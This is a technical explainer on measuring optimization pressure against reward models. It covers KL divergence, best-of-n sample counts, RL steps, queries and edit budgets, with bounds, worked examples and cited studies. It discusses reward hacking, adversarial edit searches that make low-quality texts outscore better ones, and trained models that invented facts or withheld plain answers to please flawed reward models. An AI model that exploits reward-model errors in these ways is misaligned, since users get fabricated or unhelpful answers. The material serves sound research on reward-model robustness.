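# Units for measuring optimization pressure against reward models

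## What the five budget units count

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models because training a language model requires far more judgements than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a raw language model into a chat assistant, an algorithm adjusts the language model until its responses score highly on the reward model. A reward model can also rank finished drafts so that the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

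A reward model's score is an estimate, and a hard enough search for high scores finds responses whose scores are wrong. Studies of this problem therefore have to state how hard the search was. Between them, they use at least five units: KL divergence, samples, training steps, queries and edits. One study may report that a reward model held up against 256 samples per prompt and another that it failed within 500 edits. A reader cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the two results disagree.

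### Why a learned score goes wrong

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person, or another model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model R to make the following quantity small on average over all the pairs:

−log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred response, y₂ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 2.3 can't be interpreted until someone fixes a zero and a scale.

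The comparisons cover a tiny part of what a language model could write, and scores for unfamiliar responses are often wrong. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that leading reward models gave high scores to responses that had no punctuation or had random text in the middle.

Other errors look more like bad judgement. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two equally accurate reward models that pushed behaviour in nearly opposite directions. They were built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, two families of open language models, and matched so that both picked the better response in 79.8% of held-out pairs. Neither checks facts. The Qwen-based model gives higher scores to confident specifics, and language models trained against it invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of probes, a modest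 rise from 83% and 95% before that training. The Llama-based model gives higher scores to displays of diligence. Language models trained against it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

To study such errors, researchers need two scores. The proxy reward is the score that the search optimizes. The gold reward is an independent score, or a check of correctness, that the study treats as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its judgments. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, by proxy reward, was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was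 a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results on single prompts are noisy in this way, and a gold reward model can also be wrong.

The pattern is clearer when averaged over many prompts. Gold reward first rises and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising. The fall in gold reward is overoptimization. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but proxy reward was the wrong target.

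### Three ways to search for a high score

A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the one optimization starts from, usually a model already trained on example conversations. Optimization pressure is how strongly responses have been selected or trained for high proxy reward. A budget unit is any quantity a study uses to state or limit that pressure.

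Best-of-n, the simplest method, draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. No weights change, and with n = 1 the result is the reference policy.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning (RL) does change the weights. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Most setups also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The ideal solution to this penalized problem, called exponential tilting, multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by the exponential of the scaled proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. No other policy earns more expected proxy reward at the same KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*,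 use it as an idealized version of RL because they can compute it from stored samples without training anything.

Direct search works on one text at a time. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) starts from a response marked as worse in the preference data and makes small changes, such as swapping a word or deleting a character. Each step scores 256 altered versions and keeps the best 16 for the next step. The attack succeeds once an altered text outscores the response marked as better, whether or not it resembles what a language model would write.

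### The units

**KL divergence** measures how far the distribution of responses has moved. For one prompt it is

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π is the optimized policy, π₀ the reference policy, and the sum runs over all responses y. In words, it is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over responses drawn from the optimized policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

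KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy, but not in which direction. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example in which the reference policy chooses among three responses with probability 1/3 each. A policy that chooses them with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.280 nats away, while one with probabilities 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is only 0.013 nats away. If all three responses are worthless and the reward model wrongly gives the second one a score of 1, the first policy receives 0.15 in undeserved reward, less than the reference policy's 1/3, and the second receives 0.40.

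A KL figure also needs a stated denominator, such as prompts or tokens. Aouad and colleagues limit the average KL over prompts, so a policy can stay within the limit while having a high KL on a few of them. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) instead lets the limit grow in proportion to response length. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit is about 0.5 nats for a 50-token response and about 5 nats for a 500-token response.

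Samples, steps and queries measure resources spent. **Samples** are responses drawn from a policy, so best-of-256 uses 256 samples per prompt. An **RL step** is one update of the weights from a batch of scored responses. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, a batch holds 64 prompts with 8 responses each. Another laboratory may use a batch ten times larger or a higher learning rate, so step counts are useful for comparison only within one setup. For example, Bukharin and colleagues report that RLHF against their hardened reward models ran for three times as many steps without reward hacking, which is the exploitation of a reward model's errors.

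A **query** is one call to the reward model that returns a score. The attack by Tamber and colleagues makes 256 queries per search step. A query count doesn't reflect what other information the attacker has. For example, the HotFlip variant uses the reward model's gradients to guess which token swaps will raise the score, so its 256 queries should be more likely to find a higher score than 256 chosen without gradients.

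**Edit distance** is the smallest number of character, word or token changes that turn one text into another. A limit on it restricts which texts are allowed. Replacing "nine" with "nineteen" is one edit in words and four in characters. The distance depends only on the first and last texts, so it can be smaller than the number of search steps, because a later swap may overwrite an earlier one. It also doesn't measure search effort, since an attacker limited to three edits might try ten candidates or ten million.

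### Per prompt or per run, allowed or used

A budget of 256 can mean 256 for each prompt or 256 in total, which is a large difference. The table compares two experiments by Wang and colleagues with the attack by Tamber and colleagues. The products are calculated from the published settings.

| | Best-of-n | RL | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget as stated | 256 samples per prompt | 600 steps | up to 512 search steps per text |
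| Scores per prompt | 256 | 8 per visit, about 31 over the run | up to 131,072 |
| Scores in the whole run | 256,000 (1,000 prompts) | 307,200 | grows with the number of texts attacked |
| KL divergence | at most about 4.5 nats | followed out to 64 nats | no figure |

Over the whole run, RL used a fifth more scores than best-of-n but went about 14 times as far in KL divergence. Best-of-n starts afresh on every prompt, whereas each RL step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and what the policy learns on one prompt changes its responses to all the others. Per prompt, however, best-of-n used about eight times as many scores as RL.

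A total for the whole run also doesn't show how a study divided it between prompts and responses per prompt. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) caps the number of prompts multiplied by the number of responses per prompt. If every response uses the same amount of the budget, its estimate of the sampling error is smallest with one response per prompt and as many prompts as possible. That may be a sensible way to divide a training budget, but under best-of-n the same split would remove all the optimization pressure, because the reference policy's only response to each prompt would always be selected.

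Per-prompt counts can also leave out a training run. When Bukharin and colleagues compared attacks on reward models, their own method generated 4 responses per prompt, while two older methods that swap in synonyms or change the style had 50 attempts. The figure of 4 does not include the RL training they had first used to optimize the attacking policy against the reward model.

The budget a study allows can also differ from what the search uses. Tamber and colleagues allow 512 steps and separately record how many each attack took, which is good practice, but they count a failed attack as 512 steps in the average. An average of 300 could therefore mean that every attack took about 300 steps, or that half finished in 88 and the other half failed. The average needs to be reported with the success rate so that readers can distinguish these cases.

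KL penalties cause a similar confusion. Wang and colleagues use a penalty weight of 0.005 in their main RL runs. This penalizes divergence without capping it, so the KL divergence that a run reaches has to be measured afterwards. Limits on each round don't cap the total change either. Wahi points out that when an optimizer keeps revising a prompt, many small permitted edits can add up to a large change.

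### What a conversion can be

Anyone combining results across these studies has to answer two questions, one of which is how to convert a result from one unit into another. That question has four possible answers.

Some conversions between units are exact. Best-of-n scores each sample once, so n samples take n queries, and in RL the number of training queries is steps times prompts per step times responses per prompt. Other conversions give only upper bounds. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the 4.5 nats for n = 256.

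A third kind of conversion uses a curve fitted in one setup. Gao and colleagues observed that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps. With a large enough penalty, the growth levelled off, and a larger policy diverged less in the same number of steps. There is little reason to expect the curve's numbers to hold in other people's training runs.

Sometimes one unit can't be converted into another. Wahi notes that a cap on edits to a prompt gives no useful limit on KL divergence, because one added line can change a model's behaviour completely while a long addition may do almost nothing. Edits to a response have the same problem, since a one-word edit might insert either a common synonym or a string that the reference policy would write once in a billion responses.

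Even a perfect conversion between units would not establish how much pressure two methods applied. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect.

The ranking of reward models can also change with the budget, even within one unit. Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring of n responses, so its selections come from a narrower part of the score range as n grows. At n = 64, nearly half of them come from the top 1% of scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores stays almost invisible until n approaches 1/δ. For a flaw in the top thousandth, 16 samples have a 1.6% chance of reaching it and 1,000 samples have a 63% chance. A reward model with that flaw could therefore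 beat its rivals at a small n but lose to them at a large one. Tamber and colleagues similarly found that weak budgets in direct search can make a reward model look more robust than it is.

Changing the budget unit could reverse the ranking of two reward models. For example, one model might overrate responses with random text in the middle, while another might overrate confident fabrications. A fluent reference policy seldom writes random text but often makes things up, so a test that counts samples would rank the first model higher. An attacker limited to five word edits can easily insert random text but has little room to invent a convincing study, so a test with that limit would rank the second model higher.

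## Proofs that convert samples into KL divergence

Studies that use best-of-n usually calculate its KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples, instead of measuring it. The formula has no term for the prompt, the reference policy or the reward model because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or adding 10 to it, would not change which response scores highest. The formula is accurate for long, varied responses with finely graded scores, but it can be several nats too high when responses repeat or scores tie.

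### Deriving the formula

Each response has a quantile u, the fraction of reference responses that score no higher than it does. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of the reference policy's responses. We assume for now that no two draws have the same score, so the quantile of a single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Best-of-n returns a response at or below quantile u only if all n draws land at or below u. Each draw does so with probability u, so all n do so with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability density of the returned response's quantile:

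n u^(n−1)

The reference policy's density is 1 at every quantile, so the best-of-n density, n u^(n−1), is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u. With n = 4, a response at the very top becomes 4 times as likely, the median response half as likely, and a response at quantile 0.1 only 0.4% as likely.

KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns:

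KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log( n u^(n−1) ) du

= log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log u du

= log n − (n − 1)/n

The last line follows because the remaining integral, the average of log u under this density, equals −1/n.

| Samples per prompt, n | KL from the formula (nats) | exp(KL + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 17.0 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 65.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1,001 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 60,001 |

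The right-hand column converts nats back to samples. For large n, the term (n − 1)/n is close to 1, so KL is about log n − 1 and n is about exp(KL + 1). This approximation overestimates n by about one, which matters at n = 4 but makes little difference at n = 64.

Each extra nat therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7. Wang and colleagues followed their RL runs out to 64 nats. Best-of-n would need at least 1.7 × 10²⁸ samples per prompt to reach the same point. It can test a reward model over roughly the first ten nats, but beyond that it needs too many samples to be practical.

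### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Many papers have treated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disprove this with a reference policy that can write only two responses, each half the time. One scores 0 and the other scores 1. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws are the worse one, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true divergence is

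KL = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

At n = 4, the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16, it is 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, because selection can at most return the better response every time, which only doubles its probability.

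The derivation fails here because it assumed that no two draws share a score. If the possible responses are lined up by score from 0 to 1, each occupying an interval as wide as its reference probability, best-of-n returns the response occupying the interval from a to b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The formula gives more weight to the top of that interval than to the bottom, although both represent the same response. The correct factor by which best-of-n multiplies the response's reference probability is the average of n u^(n−1) over the interval. Because x log x is convex, this averaging can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

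Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same bound differently, using the data processing inequality. Applying the same operation to draws from two distributions can't make the distributions easier to tell apart. The formula is the exact divergence between the two distributions of quantiles, and turning each quantile into a score, then each score into a response, can't increase that divergence.

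The proof by Beirami and colleagues requires every response to have a different score. Mroueh's proof needs only a weaker condition, which holds if best-of-n chooses at random among tied winners. Mroueh also shows that the formula is exact if each response has its own score, there are infinitely many possible responses, and the distribution of scores has no jumps or gaps. A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so it never fully meets these conditions.

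It can come extremely close, though. When all scores differ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is too high by at most

2n(n − 1) × (the probability that two independent reference responses are identical).

A 100-token response has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the reference policy gives each token a probability of 0.8. If no response to the prompt is more likely than that, the error at n = 1,000 is below 0.0005 nats.

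The formula is looser for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested it on four hand-picked prompts with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using the reference policy's own log probability as the reward. For prompts with little variety in their answers, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. In general, if the highest-scoring response has reference probability ε, the true divergence levels off at log(1/ε), so the formula's error starts to grow once n is well past 1/ε.

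The true divergence can also rise in stages. In another of their examples, a policy has five possible responses. The highest-scoring one has probability 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n almost always returns the best of the four common responses because the rare one almost never appears in the sample, and direct calculation gives a KL of about 1.4 nats. The KL is 5.7 nats at n = 10,000 and eventually levels off at 9.2. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 8.2 at n = 10,000, and it keeps rising with n.

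Beirami and colleagues describe published curves of reward against KL as conservative, because best-of-n earned its reward with no more divergence than the formula gives. In a robustness test, though, overestimating the divergence makes the reward model appear to withstand more of it than it did. If gold reward starts to fall at n = 1,000, a plot based on the formula puts the fall at 5.91 nats, but the true divergence may have been much smaller.

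### Estimating the divergence from the chosen response

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses one extra piece of information, the reference policy's probability for the response that best-of-n returned. Calling that probability ε, the estimate is

(1 − ε)ⁿ [ log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ] log( [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ] / ε ).

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that a response with probability ε appears at least once in n draws. The second half of the expression treats the returned response as the best possible and counts all its copies as a single text. The first half covers lower-ranked responses and assumes, as the original derivation did, that those draws never repeat.

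The estimate nearly matches the old formula when nε is tiny and approaches log(1/ε) when nε is large, which is where the true divergence levels off if the returned response is the best one. For the two-response policy at n = 4, the estimate is 0.50 nats, closer to the true 0.46 than the old formula's 0.64.

The estimator has a weaker guarantee than the formula. The expression is a proven upper bound if ε is the probability of the best response that the reference policy could write, but in practice nobody knows which response that is. If ε is instead the probability of the response actually returned, Beirami and colleagues only conjecture that the estimate is an upper bound on average. They found no counterexample in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, and they prove that the estimate always lies between zero and the old formula.

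Single estimates can also be noisy. In the five-response example, ε is 0.0001 if the rare response is drawn and about 0.25 if it isn't, so the two estimates are far apart. Averaging over several batches of n draws reduces the noise but requires more samples.

### A flaw in one response in a thousand

Suppose 1 in 1,000 reference responses contains a flaw, and the reward model gives every flawed response a score of 1 and every other response a score of 0. Best-of-n picks at random among responses tied for the highest score. This simplifies the previous section's example of a flaw in the top thousandth of scores.

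With n = 1,000, best-of-n returns a flawed response 63.2% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Each flawed response becomes 632 times as likely as before. The remaining 36.8% of the time, best-of-n returns an ordinary response, and each of those keeps about 0.368 of its former probability. The divergence is

KL = 0.632 log(632) + 0.368 log(0.368) = 3.71 nats.

The formula gives 5.91. At smaller n the relative error is far worse:

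| n | Flaw returned | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.34 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.71 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 6.91 | 8.21 |

At n = 100, the formula's value is about ten times too high, because nine times out of ten all 100 responses tie. Best-of-n then picks one at random, which amounts to sampling once from the reference policy.

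The improved estimator doesn't fix this. It corrects for repeats of the same text, but here different texts can tie. A thousand flawed responses might be a thousand different essays, each with a tiny probability, and the estimator would then return almost exactly 5.91 nats.

If best-of-n breaks ties at random, its KL divergence over responses equals its KL divergence over scores. When a reward model gives only a few distinct scores, a researcher can therefore calculate the divergence by estimating how often the reference policy earns each one. For example, if half of the reference responses pass a pass-or-fail correctness check, the divergence cannot exceed 0.693 nats, however many samples are drawn and however long or varied the responses are.

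Returning the flaw every time requires 6.91 nats of KL divergence, the logarithm of 1,000. Rewind-and-repeat, which Beirami and colleagues also analyse, can do this by drawing responses until one reaches a set score, then returning it. If a fraction w of reference responses reach that score, the method needs 1/w draws on average and its KL divergence is exactly log(1/w), with or without ties.

In this example, rewind-and-repeat uses 1,000 draws on average, the same as best-of-1,000. Rewind-and-repeat returns the flaw 100% of the time and has a divergence of 6.91 nats, while best-of-1,000 returns it 63.2% of the time and has a divergence of 3.71 nats. Best-of-1,000 always makes 1,000 draws, regardless of whether or when it draws a flawed one. So readers can't work out the KL divergence from a sample count unless the study also states the stopping rule.

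Rewind-and-repeat has its own conversion from samples. If the method stops at draw M, then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of its KL divergence, and a success on the first draw counts as zero. Beirami and colleagues prove this for any reference policy and threshold. The estimate requires no access to the reference policy's probabilities. It does need averaging over many runs, since a run that stops at the first draw gives 0 nats and one that stops at the thousandth gives about 7.5.

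### Bits of optimization and other divergences

"Bits of optimization" also measure selection pressure. For best-of-n, the number of bits is log₂ n, so each doubling of the samples adds one bit. Best-of-1,000 is 9.97 bits.

A bit is 0.693 nats, so 9.97 bits is 6.91 nats. This is the divergence of a policy that always returns a response from the top 1/n of scores, as rewind-and-repeat does with a suitable threshold. For large n, best-of-n returns such a response only about 63% of the time, and its divergence is about one nat lower. Multiplying bits of optimization by 0.693 and subtracting 1 therefore gives the value of the KL formula for large n.

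The connection becomes clearer with the Rényi divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ π(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α).

As before, π is the optimized policy and π₀ the reference policy. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to the responses whose probabilities rose most. For best-of-n, Mroueh proves that

D_α ≤ 1/(α − 1) × log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ).

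As α grows, the bound approaches log n. In this limit, Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any response's probability has risen, and best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely. Bits of optimization are therefore an upper limit on how much selection can favour a single response, while KL divergence is the average log change in probability over all the responses returned.

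Reversing the two policies in the KL divergence gives a very different number. The reversed version averages over the reference policy's responses, so it measures how much less likely the optimized policy is to produce them. Mroueh calls this forward KL and bounds it by n − 1 − log n. The table compares several of these bounds with the values calculated for the 1-in-1,000 flaw. Total variation is the share of probability that has moved from some responses to others.

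| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | Bound at n = 1,000 | Flaw example at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n | 5.91 | 3.71 |
| Rényi, order 2 | log( n²/(2n − 1) ) | 6.22 | 5.99 |
| Rényi, infinite order | log n | 6.91 | 6.45 |
| Reversed KL | n − 1 − log n | 992 | 0.99 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.992 | 0.631 |

The reversed KL bound is a thousand times too high in the flaw example. When all scores differ, best-of-1,000 multiplies the probability of the median response by about 10⁻²⁹⁸, and the logarithms of such tiny factors dominate the average. In the flaw example, the median response ties with nearly all the others and keeps about 37% of its probability. Measured by reversed KL, the policy would seem to have hardly moved, even though most of its responses now contain the flaw.

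The infinite-order Rényi divergence is more sensitive to rare flaws than KL divergence, which is an average and can stay low even when a small set of bad responses becomes much more likely. In the flaw example at n = 100, the KL divergence is only 0.34 nats, but flawed responses are already 95 times as likely as before, so the infinite-order Rényi divergence is log 95, or 4.55 nats.

### Selecting in blocks or at random

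Some systems select among candidates while the response is still being written. Blockwise best-of-n draws n continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats from there. Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence is at most the best-of-n formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks. For a 100-token response in ten blocks with four candidates per block, the bound is 6.4 nats, compared with 0.64 nats for ordinary best-of-4, although both methods generate 400 tokens. Anyone reporting a sample count for such a system therefore has to specify whether a sample is a block or a whole response.

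Soft best-of-n weakens the selection instead. It draws n responses and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward). At β = 0 every draw has the same chance, so the result is the reference policy. As β grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if all scores lie between 0 and R, then

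KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−βR)) ).

The bound is zero at β = 0 and approaches log n as β grows, where it is up to one nat looser than the ordinary formula. The ordinary formula is also an upper bound here, because any rule that picks one of n draws can return a response from a given set only if at least one draw landed in that set. Best-of-n already favours the top scores as strongly as this constraint allows. For n = 1,000, the new bound is tighter when βR is below about 6.4.

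Aminian and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model as the reference policy and another language model to judge quality. With a weak reward model, the quality of ordinary best-of-n outputs fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

Under soft selection, n alone no longer gives an informative upper bound on the divergence, which also depends on the size of the scores. In the flaw example with 1,000 samples, β = 1 returns the flaw 0.27% of the time at a divergence of about 0.001 nats, while β = 7 returns it 38% of the time at 1.97 nats. A second reward model that scored the same flaw 7 instead of 1 would reach 38% at β = 1. Ordinary best-of-n would give the same results with either reward model, but a soft best-of-n test with the same n and β would make the second look far less robust, only because its scores are on a larger scale.

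## Proofs about what a KL budget can buy

A KL budget limits how far optimization can raise the average reward, but only if very high scores are rare enough under the reference policy. When scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a budget of K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). When very high scores are not rare enough, a policy can reach an enormous average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy.

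### The square-root bound

Let R be the reward of a response drawn from the reference policy, and μ its average. The bound requires R to be sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means that for every number t,

log E₀[ exp( t(R − μ) ) ] ≤ t²σ²/2,

where E₀ is the average over reference responses. A normal distribution meets this condition with equality when σ is its standard deviation. Other distributions meet it if scores far from the average are about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution.

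The proof compares the optimized policy π with a tilted policy π_t, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(tR) and rescales. Let K be the KL divergence of π from the reference policy, and G the amount by which π raises the average reward. Substituting the definition of π_t into the KL formula gives

KL(π from π_t) = K − tG + log E₀[ exp( t(R − μ) ) ].

KL divergence is never negative, so for every positive t,

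G ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues prove the bound in essentially this way. Mroueh also proves it and points out that a better algorithm can't exceed it, because the proof doesn't depend on how π was produced.

The 5.91 nats that the formula gives for best-of-1,000 therefore allow a gain of at most 3.44σ. The 64 nats that Wang and colleagues reached with RL allow at most 11.3σ. Doubling the maximum gain takes four times as many nats.

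For normally distributed rewards, exponential tilting reaches the limit exactly. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(tR) raises its mean by tσ² and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence from the original distribution is then t²σ²/2 nats, and setting this equal to K gives a gain of σ√(2K).

For other rewards, σ can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 responses has a flaw that scores 1 and all the others score 0. The standard deviation is 0.032, and best-of-1,000 raises the average by 0.631, or 20 standard deviations, for 3.71 nats, although √(2K) is only 2.7. The bound still holds, because the smallest σ that meets the sub-Gaussian condition here is 0.27, which allows a gain of 0.73. A researcher who used the standard deviation of sampled scores instead would badly underestimate the gain possible at 3.71 nats.

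### What the bound implies for gold reward

The bound applies to any score, including the gold reward, and limits decreases as well as increases. If gold reward is sub-Gaussian, a policy at K nats can't lose more than √(2K) times the gold reward's σ. This guarantee is weak because a policy at 5.91 nats could still lose up to 3.44σ.

Wahi gives a version for the reward model's error, the difference between proxy and gold reward. If the error always lies in an interval of width M, its average can change by at most M√(K/2). This bound reaches M at K = 2 nats and is useless beyond that, because the average can't change by more than the interval's width anyway.

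Neither result explains why gold reward should rise and then fall. Mroueh derives an upper limit on gold reward with that shape by assuming that the proxy overrates responses by at least δ more for each nat of KL. The limit is then the square-root term minus a penalty proportional to δ, and the penalty can eventually outgrow the square-root term. The fall comes from the assumption, so the result doesn't show that overestimation will grow.

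The amount of preference data sets another limit. Aouad and colleagues model each response's gold reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution, and assume that the reference policy's choices are unrelated to gold reward. If the training data contain M comparisons and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ√( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

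With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, the data term is 6.4 nats. A larger KL budget could still raise proxy reward but couldn't raise this limit on gold reward. The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. Real reward models generalize from one response to another, so 6.4 nats isn't a suitable budget for a real training run.

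### How close best-of-n comes to the limit

For normally distributed rewards, best-of-n gains a little less than the most that any policy could gain at the same KL divergence:

| n | KL (nats) | Largest possible gain | Gain from best-of-n | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ | 92% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52σ | 2.34σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 94% |

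Best-of-n does so well because it is a form of exponential tilting. It multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by n u^(n−1), or n exp((n − 1) log u). So best-of-n is exactly the tilted policy for a reward equal to log u, and no policy with the same KL divergence achieves a higher average log u. It falls short on other rewards only to the extent that they differ in shape from log u.

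Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that only the tilted policy reaches the maximum reward for a given KL budget. They also prove that if a policy within the budget falls short of that maximum by ε, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most tε, where t is the tilting strength. This follows from the identity used in the proof above. In the normal case, best-of-1,000 falls 0.196σ short and t is 3.44/σ, so its divergence from the tilted policy is 0.67 nats.

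Their main theorem assumes that the reference policy draws every token independently from one fixed distribution, and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' scores. The KL budget K grows in proportion to response length, and n = exp(K). As responses get longer, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy, divided by the number of tokens, goes to zero. This happens because nearly all the responses with a given high reward contain the same mix of tokens, and both methods produce that mix.

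The result is weaker than it may sound because it divides the divergence by length. In the normal case, the total divergence between the two policies rises from 0.11 nats at n = 4 to 0.67 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing very slowly, even though it becomes negligible per token. The two policies can also differ in structure. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, responses have two tokens, and the best token has a 20% chance in each position. Tilting leaves the two positions independent, but best-of-2 does not. It returns the best token in both positions 7.8% of the time, whereas independence would give 11.2%, because a response with one good token often wins already.

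Real language models don't draw tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* examines whether the equivalence still holds when each token depends on earlier ones and the reward splits into local terms. For rewards between −M and M, Mroueh bounds the divergence between the two policies at any finite n, but the bound is too loose to settle the question. It contains a factor of roughly exp(2Mt − K/2), and a tilted policy can reach K nats only if 2Mt is at least K. The exponent is therefore at least about K/2, so the bound grows with the budget instead of shrinking.

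Two policies with the same KL divergence and nearly the same average reward can differ greatly in how often they produce extreme scores. Best-of-1,000, which has a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, can't make any response more than 1,000 times as likely. Tilting a normal distribution to the same KL divergence makes a response at 5σ about 79,000 times as likely. The tilted policy scores above 5σ in 5.9% of samples, compared with 0.03% for best-of-1,000. A reward model whose errors all lie above 5σ would therefore appear reliable under best-of-1,000 but fail in a training run that came close to ideal tilting.

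### Heavy tails break the bound

A given KL allows a larger gain in reward if high scores are more common than under a normal distribution. Mroueh shows that for tails that fall off exponentially, the limit on the gain has an extra term proportional to K. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, then at a KL of 5.91 nats, tilting raises the average reward by 8.1 and best-of-1,000 raises it by 6.5, or 80% as much.

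With still heavier tails, there is no limit at all. Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above t is t^(−a), for some a above 1. A new policy could give these responses a total probability of t^(−1/2) and rescale the rest. Each of them scores at least t, so the average reward rises by about t^(1/2) or more. The cost is roughly

t^(−1/2) × log( t^(−1/2) / t^(−a) ) = (a − 1/2) × t^(−1/2) × log t.

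As t grows, t^(−1/2) shrinks faster than log t grows, so the cost tends to zero while the gain increases without limit. With a = 3 and a lowest possible score of 1, the numbers are:

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t, before | After | KL (nats) | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.22 | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 0.03 | 1,500 |

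The reference rewards have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so a modest sample would look unremarkable. Best-of-1,000 wouldn't reveal the problem either. It would gain about 12 in reward at a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, because it can't increase the probability of a one-in-10¹⁸ event by more than a factor of 1,000.

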